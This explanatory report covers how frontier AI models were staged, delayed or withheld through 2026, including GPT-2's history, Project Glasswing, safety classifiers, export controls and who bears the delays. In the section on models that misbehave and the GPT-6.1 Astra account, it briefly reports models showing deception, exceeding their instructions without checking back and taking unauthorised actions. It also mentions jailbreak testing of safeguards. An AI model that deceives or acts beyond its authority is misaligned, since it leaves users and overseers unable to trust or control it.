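# Staged and delayed release of frontier AI models: effects on scientific users, and how fast capabilities spread and get cheaper

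## What does it mean to stage or delay the release of an AI model?

Staged release means opening an artificial intelligence (AI) model in steps, for example to some users first or in a smaller version first. Delayed release means waiting to let anyone use a model that already works. AI companies do both chiefly because they fear misuse, since a model that finds security holes in software will help attackers as well as defenders. Scientists and physicians who don't intend any harm also have to wait.

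The term came into use in AI in 2019, when OpenAI applied it to GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a passage). Developers then mostly dropped the practice until April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public since GPT-2.

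### How people reach a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Running it takes powerful computers. Most people use these models by subscription, through a website or an app. Others use a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Developers usually charge for API use by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Trusted access is the use of a model, or of its restricted abilities, by people or organisations that the developer or a government has vetted. In each case, the weights normally stay on computers that the developer controls, and the developer can cut a user off.

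Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such models, adds that users can get around the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further.

A model that is free to download can still be too expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release (whether a developer makes a model available) from access (whether a given person can in practice use it). It estimates what people needed in early 2025 to run two leading open-weight models on their own machines. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000 without the servers to hold them, and DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth of chips. Customers using a hosted copy of DeepSeek v3 paid $1.10 or less per million tokens. A small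 laboratory can use the hosted copy, but a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company can use the model on those records only if it can afford the hardware.

### Five dates in a model's life

A model's history holds five dates that matter to the people waiting for it:

1. First internal use, when the developer's own staff begin to work with the model.
2. First vetted outside use, when selected partners get it.
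3. General release, from which anyone may use it by subscription or through a programming interface.
4. Arrival of a substitute, meaning another model good enough to replace it for a given task.
5. Arrival of an affordable substitute, at a price that a given user can pay.

Developers rarely publish the date when internal use of a model begins. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is an exception. It gives the date as 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the partners' access on 7 April. The later dates can come in any order, and a substitute sometimes reaches the public before the original.

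The length of a delay depends on which user it is measured for. For example, suppose a developer's staff start using a new model on 1 January. Vetted partners get access on 1 February, and the public gets access on 1 June, with virology blocked. On 1 October another company releases an equally good model without the block, but at a high price. By 1 March of the next year, the price has fallen enough for a small laboratory to afford it.

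| User | What ends the wait | Wait since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted partner | First vetted outside use | 1 month |
| Programmer with a subscription | General release | 5 months |
| Virologist without trusted access | Arrival of a substitute | 9 months |
| Virologist with a small budget as well | Arrival of an affordable substitute | 14 months |

A user's delay ends on the first day that user can do the task, whether with the withheld model or another one. The delay can be counted from the model's first internal use, which measures the whole time the capability existed and the user lacked it, or from its first use by vetted outsiders, which measures the head start of the user's better-connected competitors. The second count is one month shorter for everyone in the table.

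The fourth date also depends on the task a substitute is needed for, so it can differ between two people in the same building. Someone who wants papers summarised may have had a good enough model all along, while a colleague designing proteins has to wait. As a rough guide, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models in general less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025, but the lag for a particular laboratory task may be shorter or much longer.

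### Ways of staging a release

A developer can stage a release by user, model size, region or subject. Staging by user means giving the full model to selected people first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Staging by model size means giving everyone a smaller, weaker version while holding back the large one. Staging by region means opening the model in some countries before others, for example while the company settles a legal question, so when researchers get access depends on where they live. Staging by subject means giving everyone access to the model but blocking requests on certain topics, with each request checked individually.

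The usual tool is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and flags those in a restricted subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier used with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public with almost all biology questions blocked. When the classifier flags a request, the system automatically passes it to a fallback model, Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user still gets an answer.

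To build the classifier, Anthropic's staff write rules that separate allowed from restricted content, produce training examples from the rules, and train the classifier on those examples. The classifier can mistakenly block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Anthropic sets the boundary so that the classifier blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, because it regards a single serious false negative as far worse than many false positives.

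Telling safe biology requests from dangerous ones would be hard even for a classifier that interpreted text perfectly, because much of biology is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial work and serious harm. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom in which, as Anthropic recounts, scientists isolated toxic components that make human blood pressure crash. A request for help with either job can read just like a request from someone who wants the pathogen or the toxin to cause harm. The classifier has only the text to judge by, and a capable attacker will phrase a request as a researcher would.

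Blocking a subject also changes who bears the delay. Anthropic estimated that waiting for finer safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for all users. With a broad block in place, programmers and lawyers got the model at once, while biologists had to wait. The estimate is the company's own and concerns an option it did not take, but the delay shifts to biologists whatever the exact number. As a result, the widely reported date of general release can be a poor guide to when a virologist got the model.

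### A pause in training is something else

Unlike these measures, which all apply to existing models, a pause in training affects a model that does not exist yet. In late November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that the decision did not change the availability of the company's current models.

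People easily confuse delaying training with delaying release. Nolan (2026) covered the same decision under the headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A model that starts training six weeks late will reach its first users about six weeks late if every later step takes as long as planned. But during that delay, insiders aren't using the model while outsiders wait, and no partner gains a head start.

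Nolan also reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait before it uses a much more powerful new model to help build the next one. This restricts one internal use and doesn't necessarily change the date of general release. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) lists partner-first release, slower release and paused training as things both OpenAI and Anthropic do. A company can do all three at once, with different people waiting for different reasons.

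### GPT-2, the first case

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, a large number then, and could write several coherent paragraphs on a subject the user chose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared the model would be used to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" and that it would publish only a much smaller version. That version had 124 million parameters, about 8 percent of the full size.

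In May, OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and called its new policy "staged release." It defined this as releasing a family of models gradually, so that people could study each one and discuss its effects before the next came out. It also began sharing the larger versions with partners in AI and security research, so the release was staged by both model size and user. OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November.

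OpenAI knew from the start that others could rebuild GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to gain time for a debate about what researchers should publish. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. Other developers released larger language models between August and November, so anyone willing to use another group's model could do so before OpenAI finished its release. OpenAI still kept to its schedule because it wanted the field to have one complete example of a staged release.

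During the nine months, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size, which made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI found no strong evidence of actual misuse, though it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. The staged release may have worked, or the danger may have been small to begin with.

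Opinion split within days of the announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that academic language researchers had responded largely negatively, and that some accused the company of seeking publicity. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, defended the decision, arguing that developers have to consider how others may misuse what they publish. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, thought the staging was of little use for a model so easy to replicate, but might be valuable as a precedent.

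Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director when it withheld GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on the decision in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that OpenAI had foreseen the right misuses but badly misjudged their timing, since they came years later, with much better systems. He also suspected that withholding the model had led more people to copy it, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. By his rough figures, training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 five years later, and he concluded that no one can control a technology whose price falls that fast. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the later figure even lower, at around $20.

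Clark's suspicion about the copying can't be tested, because no one can rerun 2019 with an open release. The cost argument is stronger, but its strength depends on the starting price. A university group could raise $50,000. If only a few companies could afford to train a model, outsiders would have to wait much longer to build their own, even if costs fell at the same rate.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

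After GPT-2, most developers settled on adding safeguards and then releasing their models, and researchers developed terms for the arrangements between open and closed. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane calls this controlled, remote use "structured access". His early example is GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI offered to approved users through a programming interface.

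His objection to releasing only some of a model's files is practical. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Some users could not run it, while others found the missing code elsewhere and had the complete chatbot.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from least to most open: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases let outsiders study a model more thoroughly but give the developer less control over what they do with it. A model can also become more open against the developer's will. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12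 days.

These schemes leave open who picks the early users. OpenAI chose its own partners in 2019, as did Anthropic in April 2026. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them instead, partly because outside testers who depend on a developer's goodwill may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would also take the decision away from developers, by having public bodies sort AI systems into three tiers and set the terms on which people may use each.

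## How long were the strongest models of 2026 held back, and who decided it?

In the cases with firm dates, selected users had the strongest AI models of 2026 up to 63 days before everyone else. Developers chose most of these delays. The US government asked for one, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and imposed another by law when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. OpenAI cancelled one model, and at the start of December Anthropic was holding back others with no end date.

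In the table, the days run from first vetted outside use to general release. A dash marks a missing or inapplicable entry.

| Model | First vetted access | General release | Days between | Who decided | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 9 June, as Claude Fable 5 | 63 | Anthropic | Risk of cyberattacks until safeguards were ready |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | 9 June (Mythos 5) | 9 June (Fable 5); both offline from 12 June, later restored | 0, then an interruption | US Commerce Department (the withdrawal) | National security |
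| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | Planned for "the coming weeks" | 14 or more planned | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Security, chiefly the model's hacking ability |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | — | Cancelled on 28 September; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | — | OpenAI | Failed safety tests |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 | Google | Misuse by hackers |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | By 28 October | Not by 28 October | — | Google | — |
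| Anthropic's new frontier models | — | Paused, as announced on 30 November | Open-ended | Anthropic | Misuse filters not good enough |

Counting from first internal use gives longer waits: 105 days for Mythos Preview instead of 63.

### Delays the developers chose

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations on 7 April through Project Glasswing, its programme for groups that defend computer networks or maintain critical software. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, says that Glasswing later took in about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer the same level of capability to all its users once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse.

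On 9 June Anthropic judged the safeguards ready and released Claude Fable 5. The same day it gave Glasswing members Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It expected Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview, or somewhat stronger, in most cases. After 63 days, the public therefore had at least the capability of Mythos Preview, except on subjects that Fable 5's safety classifiers blocked, where an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic put these fallbacks at fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that is an average over all users and understates how often biologists were blocked.

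Safety was the stated reason for the 63-day delay, but a shortage of computing capacity may also have contributed. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5 and rationed it. Subscribers could use the model at no extra cost until 22 June, after which they would have to buy usage credits until the company had enough capacity to return Fable 5 to its standard plans. Anthropic was short of capacity in June, so it may well have been short in April too.

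From June on, Anthropic released the public and vetted versions of its top model together, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, which also share one underlying model. Most people therefore no longer had to wait for a general release after partners got access, but vetted organisations kept their advantage in the subjects blocked in the public version.

Google's delay was much shorter. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). He wrote that a safe release at this level "requires a phased approach" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts could use Argon at first. Google also gave the US government early access, and described this as voluntary. Next, Google planned to admit subscribers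 to AI Ultra, its top consumer plan, once it was convinced that the model was robust enough (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*).

Thirteen days later, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, in a second post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan got the model along with those on AI Ultra. The public waited less than two weeks for the model that news stories on 1 October had described as withheld, and a scientist who missed those stories might not have noticed the delay.

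Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also went to selected users first. On 28 October, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its capability index, while the public could not use it.

Google has a standing arrangement to give defenders early access to advanced models, so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the recipients. Healthcare providers are included because they might be attacked, not because they do research.

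OpenAI went further and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected the model to improve most on its predecessor in working without human help, which is where such faults do the most damage. Giving the model to vetted users first would not have solved this problem, because the danger came from the model's behaviour rather than its users' intentions.

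OpenAI cancelled the model, although the headline of AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay. A cancelled model has no release date, so only a substitute could end customers' wait. OpenAI released one, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. That was 50 days after the cancellation and 17 to 47 days after the planned launch, depending on the day in October OpenAI had intended. Customers went without an improvement for some weeks, but they still had a frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched in September, before the cancellation.

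The pause that Anthropic announced on 30 November has no end date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed it in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which presents the company's recent restrictions as voluntary steps towards rules he wants for the whole industry. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the essay as saying that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found to be below the standard that more capable models require. The pause delayed some launches. It began before Amodei described it, so its start date is also uncertain.

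Anthropic had also delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring. This kind of delay narrows the gap in access between employees and outsiders, because employees have to wait too.

Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the six-week delay applies to training. Johnson's article mistakenly applied it to the model's public release. The pause in releases, which Eadicicco (2026) covered in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, will last until Anthropic is satisfied with its classifiers, which could happen before or after January.

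### The June export controls

A developer can end a delay it imposed itself whenever it likes. Anthropic could not choose when to end the interruption to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were shut down on 12 June, according to The Next Web, three days after their release.

*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, had placed both models under export controls, which restrict the supply of a technology to foreigners. The order was aimed at foreign access, but Anthropic, which disputed it, took both models offline, so American customers lost them too. Subscribers had used Fable 5 for three of the fourteen days Anthropic had promised them at no extra cost.

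Losing a model can be worse for scientists than getting it late. They can plan their work without a model they have never had, but if they lose one they have built into an analysis, they have to stop halfway or start again with something else.

Access came back unevenly. Anthropic's undated list of announcements says the company restored Mythos 5 "for a set of US organizations" after the US government approved it. By then Glasswing had members in more than fifteen countries, all of whom had qualified for Mythos 5 on 9 June, so a security team in Europe could be without the model while an American team was using it again. A notice above the original Fable 5 announcement now says both models are available again, and Hürriyet Daily News describes the suspension as brief.

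Whether the government had good grounds to restrict Fable 5 depends largely on how well the model's safeguards held. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5, the version without the safeguards, too great a cyber risk for public release. If users could easily get round the safeguards, releasing Fable 5 to the public would carry much the same risk.

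Anthropic had published some evidence on this at launch. Outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak (a general method for getting past the safeguards) in more than 1,000 hours of work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief trial. This was a warning sign, but partial progress by expert testers does not show that the safeguards were easy to break.

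### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers whom the US government had cleared. The model came in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, from most to least expensive. OpenAI held all three back from general release, although it was mainly concerned about Sol, the most capable. According to Roytburg and Nolan, OpenAI shared names with the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI expected to add more customers the following week.

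A university laboratory that wanted the model in those weeks needed two approvals, one from the company and one from the government.

President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June telling federal agencies to set up a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before its broader release. The Center for AI Safety notes that the order divided the testing among several national security organisations, including the National Security Agency. The framework did not exist yet on 26 June, so OpenAI and the government improvised.

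OpenAI's safety policy does not seem to explain the restriction. The policy has a "Cyber Critical" level for models with the most dangerous hacking abilities, and OpenAI said Sol had not reached it. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. But OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the launch, so part of the wait might have happened without any request.

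OpenAI hoped for general release "in the coming weeks". Gangwar reports that in September it launched GPT-6 Astra and then new Sol and Luna models. By then customers had newer OpenAI models to use, so the effective delay was at most about three months.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and no law required it. The company also said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". But OpenAI received the request in the same month that the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was using existing powers to create "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the regime informal and complained that it had no consistent rules.

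The lack of rules matters more for users than whether the word "voluntary" is accurate. A research group cannot tell in advance whether it will qualify for early access, because there are no published criteria, and it has no process for appealing a refusal.

The arrangements became more regular over the summer. By the end of September the government had set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic and other technology companies met Trump in Washington and signed a non-binding agreement to control the dangers of their own models. Google announced Argon the next day and said the government was getting early access.

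Argon's general release came 13 days later, so early access for the government can fit into a short delay. Whether this becomes usual depends on when the 30 days start. If the government receives a model while the developer is still testing it, the review may not delay the public release at all. If the government receives it only after the developer has finished testing, the review could delay the release by up to a month.

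Amodei wants laws to make some of these steps compulsory. He proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Ortutay reports that he also suggests a ban on training or deploying models above set levels of capability unless their safety has improved to match. According to Johnson, a federal body called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a pause is warranted.

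Under a law like this, companies and their customers could know the criteria beforehand, which they could not in June. But a developer could no longer release a model on its own judgement, and some delays that are now voluntary would become legal prohibitions.

### Waits that depend on the country

Apart from the uneven return of Mythos 5, the delays of 2026 applied to Americans as much as to anyone else. An older kind of delay affects only some countries. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, measures this delay across 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The EU got 11 percent of these releases later than the United States or not at all. For the UK, the figure was 7 percent.

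The researchers counted 68 such cases. They seem to have counted a model withheld from both markets as two cases, since 11 percent of 375 is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26, for a total of about 67. Meta had the highest rates, with about 26 percent of its releases late or missing in the EU and about 15 percent in the UK.

GovAI's researchers thought regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, though not necessarily the only one. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video ran into more difficulty than text-only models. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, and the researchers attributed the EU's higher rate to stricter enforcement and to regulators taking longer to clarify how the rules apply. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such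 as a shortage of computing power or a lack of support for a language.

Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model available at the time. The researchers identified the best model using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by overall performance. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model. The EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic did not offer Claude 3 Opus there through its web app. Even then, Europeans could use the model through the programming interface from the same day as Americans, so scientists who could write a short program, or had a colleague who could, did not have to wait.

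That wait was eight days longer than the public's wait for a counterpart to Claude Mythos Preview, but it was much easier to get around. In 2026, outsiders could not get into Project Glasswing, however well they could program.

Delays in the EU and UK generally became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model in the data came late to either market. GovAI's researchers suggest that the companies had grown from research groups into businesses with experienced legal departments and a stronger incentive to sell everywhere. They also think that regulators had made the rules clearer. Both changes happened over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

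The researchers inferred the causes from public sources and call their attributions tentative. A company that dislikes a law has a motive to blame it for a late release, so the figure of 56 may be too high. Other researchers gave extensive feedback on the report, but it was not formally peer reviewed. All four companies are American, so the report leaves out Chinese and European developers. The headline percentages also combine late releases with models that never arrived, and count minor updates the same as major new models.

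A bigger drawback for 2026 is that the measure compares Europe with the United States, so a model withheld from the public in both places does not count as delayed. The delay rate for public releases fell to zero just as developers began to reserve some of their strongest models for selected organisations. GovAI's researchers note this and cite Claude Mythos, GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as examples. They also mention the June export controls, which came after their data ended, and conclude that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

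The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release. The act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and applied to only the last ten months of the data. Regulators could not enforce them until August 2026, so the study cannot show whether enforcement has brought regional delays back.

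## Why hold a model back, and whom does that delay?

AI developers say they hold models back to give defenders time to repair software, because they fear misuse in biology, and because some models have behaved unreliably. Critics suspect other reasons, such as a shortage of computing capacity or a desire for publicity or commercial advantage. Whatever the reason, a delay affects only people who can't get a similar model elsewhere, and it may last longer for defenders and scientists than for skilled attackers.

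### Time to repair software

Anthropic said it withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's large increase in capabilities. In a progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), it added that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Anthropic expected its partners to gain an advantage over attackers in the meantime, but did not expect the advantage to last. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards.

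A head start can work in software because a fix lasts and is easy to copy. Once developers fix a security hole and users install the update, a better model will not help an attacker exploit that hole. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Open-source software was much slower to benefit. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the 90 days it allows before publishing a flaw. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard showed that maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported findings of all severities, or 12 percent.

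Even these figures are disputed. VulnCheck, a security company that sells data on vulnerabilities, found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger for the same date (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Its researcher Patrick Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch two months earlier in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He also found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the findings as critical or high severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent.

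However, the public dashboard leaves out many repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that it covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic itself reports, so it omits fixes that Microsoft or Cisco quietly makes to its own products. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the whole programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, far more than the dashboard listed.

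The slow step in fixing vulnerabilities is human work. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many of those projects, stopped all its security operations for almost three weeks in September and October so that people could rest. By contrast, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were repairing their own code, so they did not have to wait for a volunteer. A few more weeks of exclusive access do little for a project whose maintainers can't keep up with the reports they already have.

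### Biology has no patches

In September Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of them involved gain-of-function research, in which scientists enhance a pathogen to study it. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence of serious dual-use research linked to state actors "who routinely evade our access controls", though it did not think that Claude's help made an attack imminent. The cases are a reason to worry about misuse, but they also suggest that the controls may not stop the most capable offenders.

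A head start is less useful against a new virus than against a software flaw because a vaccine takes much longer to deliver than a software update. Defenders have to know roughly what virus to expect, develop a vaccine, test it on people, and make and distribute it. That usually takes years, so a head start of some weeks would end long before they had finished. Biologists also can't list the body's weaknesses and fix them one by one, as programmers can with a browser.

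Some biological defences do resemble software. Companies that make DNA to order use screening programs to catch dangerous sequences, and Bettelheim and Owens cite researchers who warn that AI models can design sequences to evade these programs. Vetted users could look for gaps in the screening before a model's release, much as Mozilla did with Firefox. But better screening would protect only against people who order DNA from companies that screen.

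A developer that holds back a model until software flaws are fixed can release it once users have installed the fixes. Biology has no comparable endpoint, so a developer has a reason to block use of the model for biology indefinitely. Anthropic says safe access will require evidence about users' accounts and institutions. Until a developer can check that evidence, its block also keeps out people who would design vaccines.

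### Models that misbehave

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents involving its models' behaviour in the summer. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's models had been running without their normal cybersecurity safeguards during a test, so the incidents do not show how often customers would encounter such behaviour.

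When a developer holds back a model because it deceives users, even vetted outsiders have to wait until the developer fixes it. Scientists may lose little from this delay, because such a model could ruin an analysis without anyone noticing.

### Other explanations

According to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had delayed Mythos because it lacked computing capacity. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for investors' money, so it had a motive to say this, but Anthropic's rationing of Claude Fable 5 in June makes the claim plausible. However, a shortage does not explain why Anthropic chose partners whose software many other organisations depend on, or why Fable 5 refuses biology questions from customers who pay the full price.

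The evidence for a publicity motive is mixed. In April, the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* described the decision to hold Mythos Preview back as evidence of seriousness. It also mentioned that the security company Aisle had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. But by June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathised with the cynics because Anthropic had released a version of the model only two months after calling it too dangerous.

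The quick release is weak evidence, because Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to release such models once it had better safeguards. Aisle's result matters more, because if public models could find the same flaws, the danger was smaller than Anthropic suggested and people without access were missing less. But Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, and the institute, a government body, has no stake in Anthropic's publicity. *The Day After Mythos* considers the marketing and computing explanations and leans toward accepting Anthropic's stated reason. The independent software developer Simon Willison, who had no access himself, thought the security risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

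Commercial advantage better explains some of the limits on released models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 refuses requests related to distillation (training a cheaper model on another model's answers) and gives worse answers to questions about building advanced AI. Both limits hinder competitors, although a distilled copy might also lack the original's safeguards. Withholding a whole model, however, loses the company sales. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that controlled access protects a company's subscription income and its hold on customers whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company that profits from restriction and does not bear the harm of preventing defensive work may therefore restrict more than is good for society.

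### Who finds another way in?

Commey's main contribution is a mathematical model of who has to wait, with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, distil it, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign one. Distributed defenders, such as independent software maintainers, often lack those options. Opportunists, who are attackers with few resources, mostly use whatever is public.

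Each adversary or defender finds an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate, λ. The chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ. Commey's example uses rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years.

When someone has several independent routes, their rates add up. Suppose that both groups can wait for an open-weight model, at a rate of 0.40, or for a competitor's product, at 0.30. That gives each of them 0.70. If adversaries can also steal a model, at a rate of 0.25, their total is 0.95. (This split is invented; Commey gives only the totals.)

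Commey compares the groups by adding up the years in which each has the capability, counting later years for less. With a discount rate ρ, the expected total under restriction is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). This rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more use of the capability than defenders exactly when adversaries have the higher λ. Commey calls this "access inversion". At the paper's discount rate of 0.35, immediate access would give either group 2.86 discounted years. Restriction cuts this to 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. These are averages, and at the same rates a given defender would still find a substitute before a given adversary 42 percent of the time.

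We can also compare them by who still lacks a substitute after one year, and so would have access then only if the developer had released the model.

| Group | λ | Average wait | Have a substitute after one year | Have access only because of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Very long | Almost none | Almost all |

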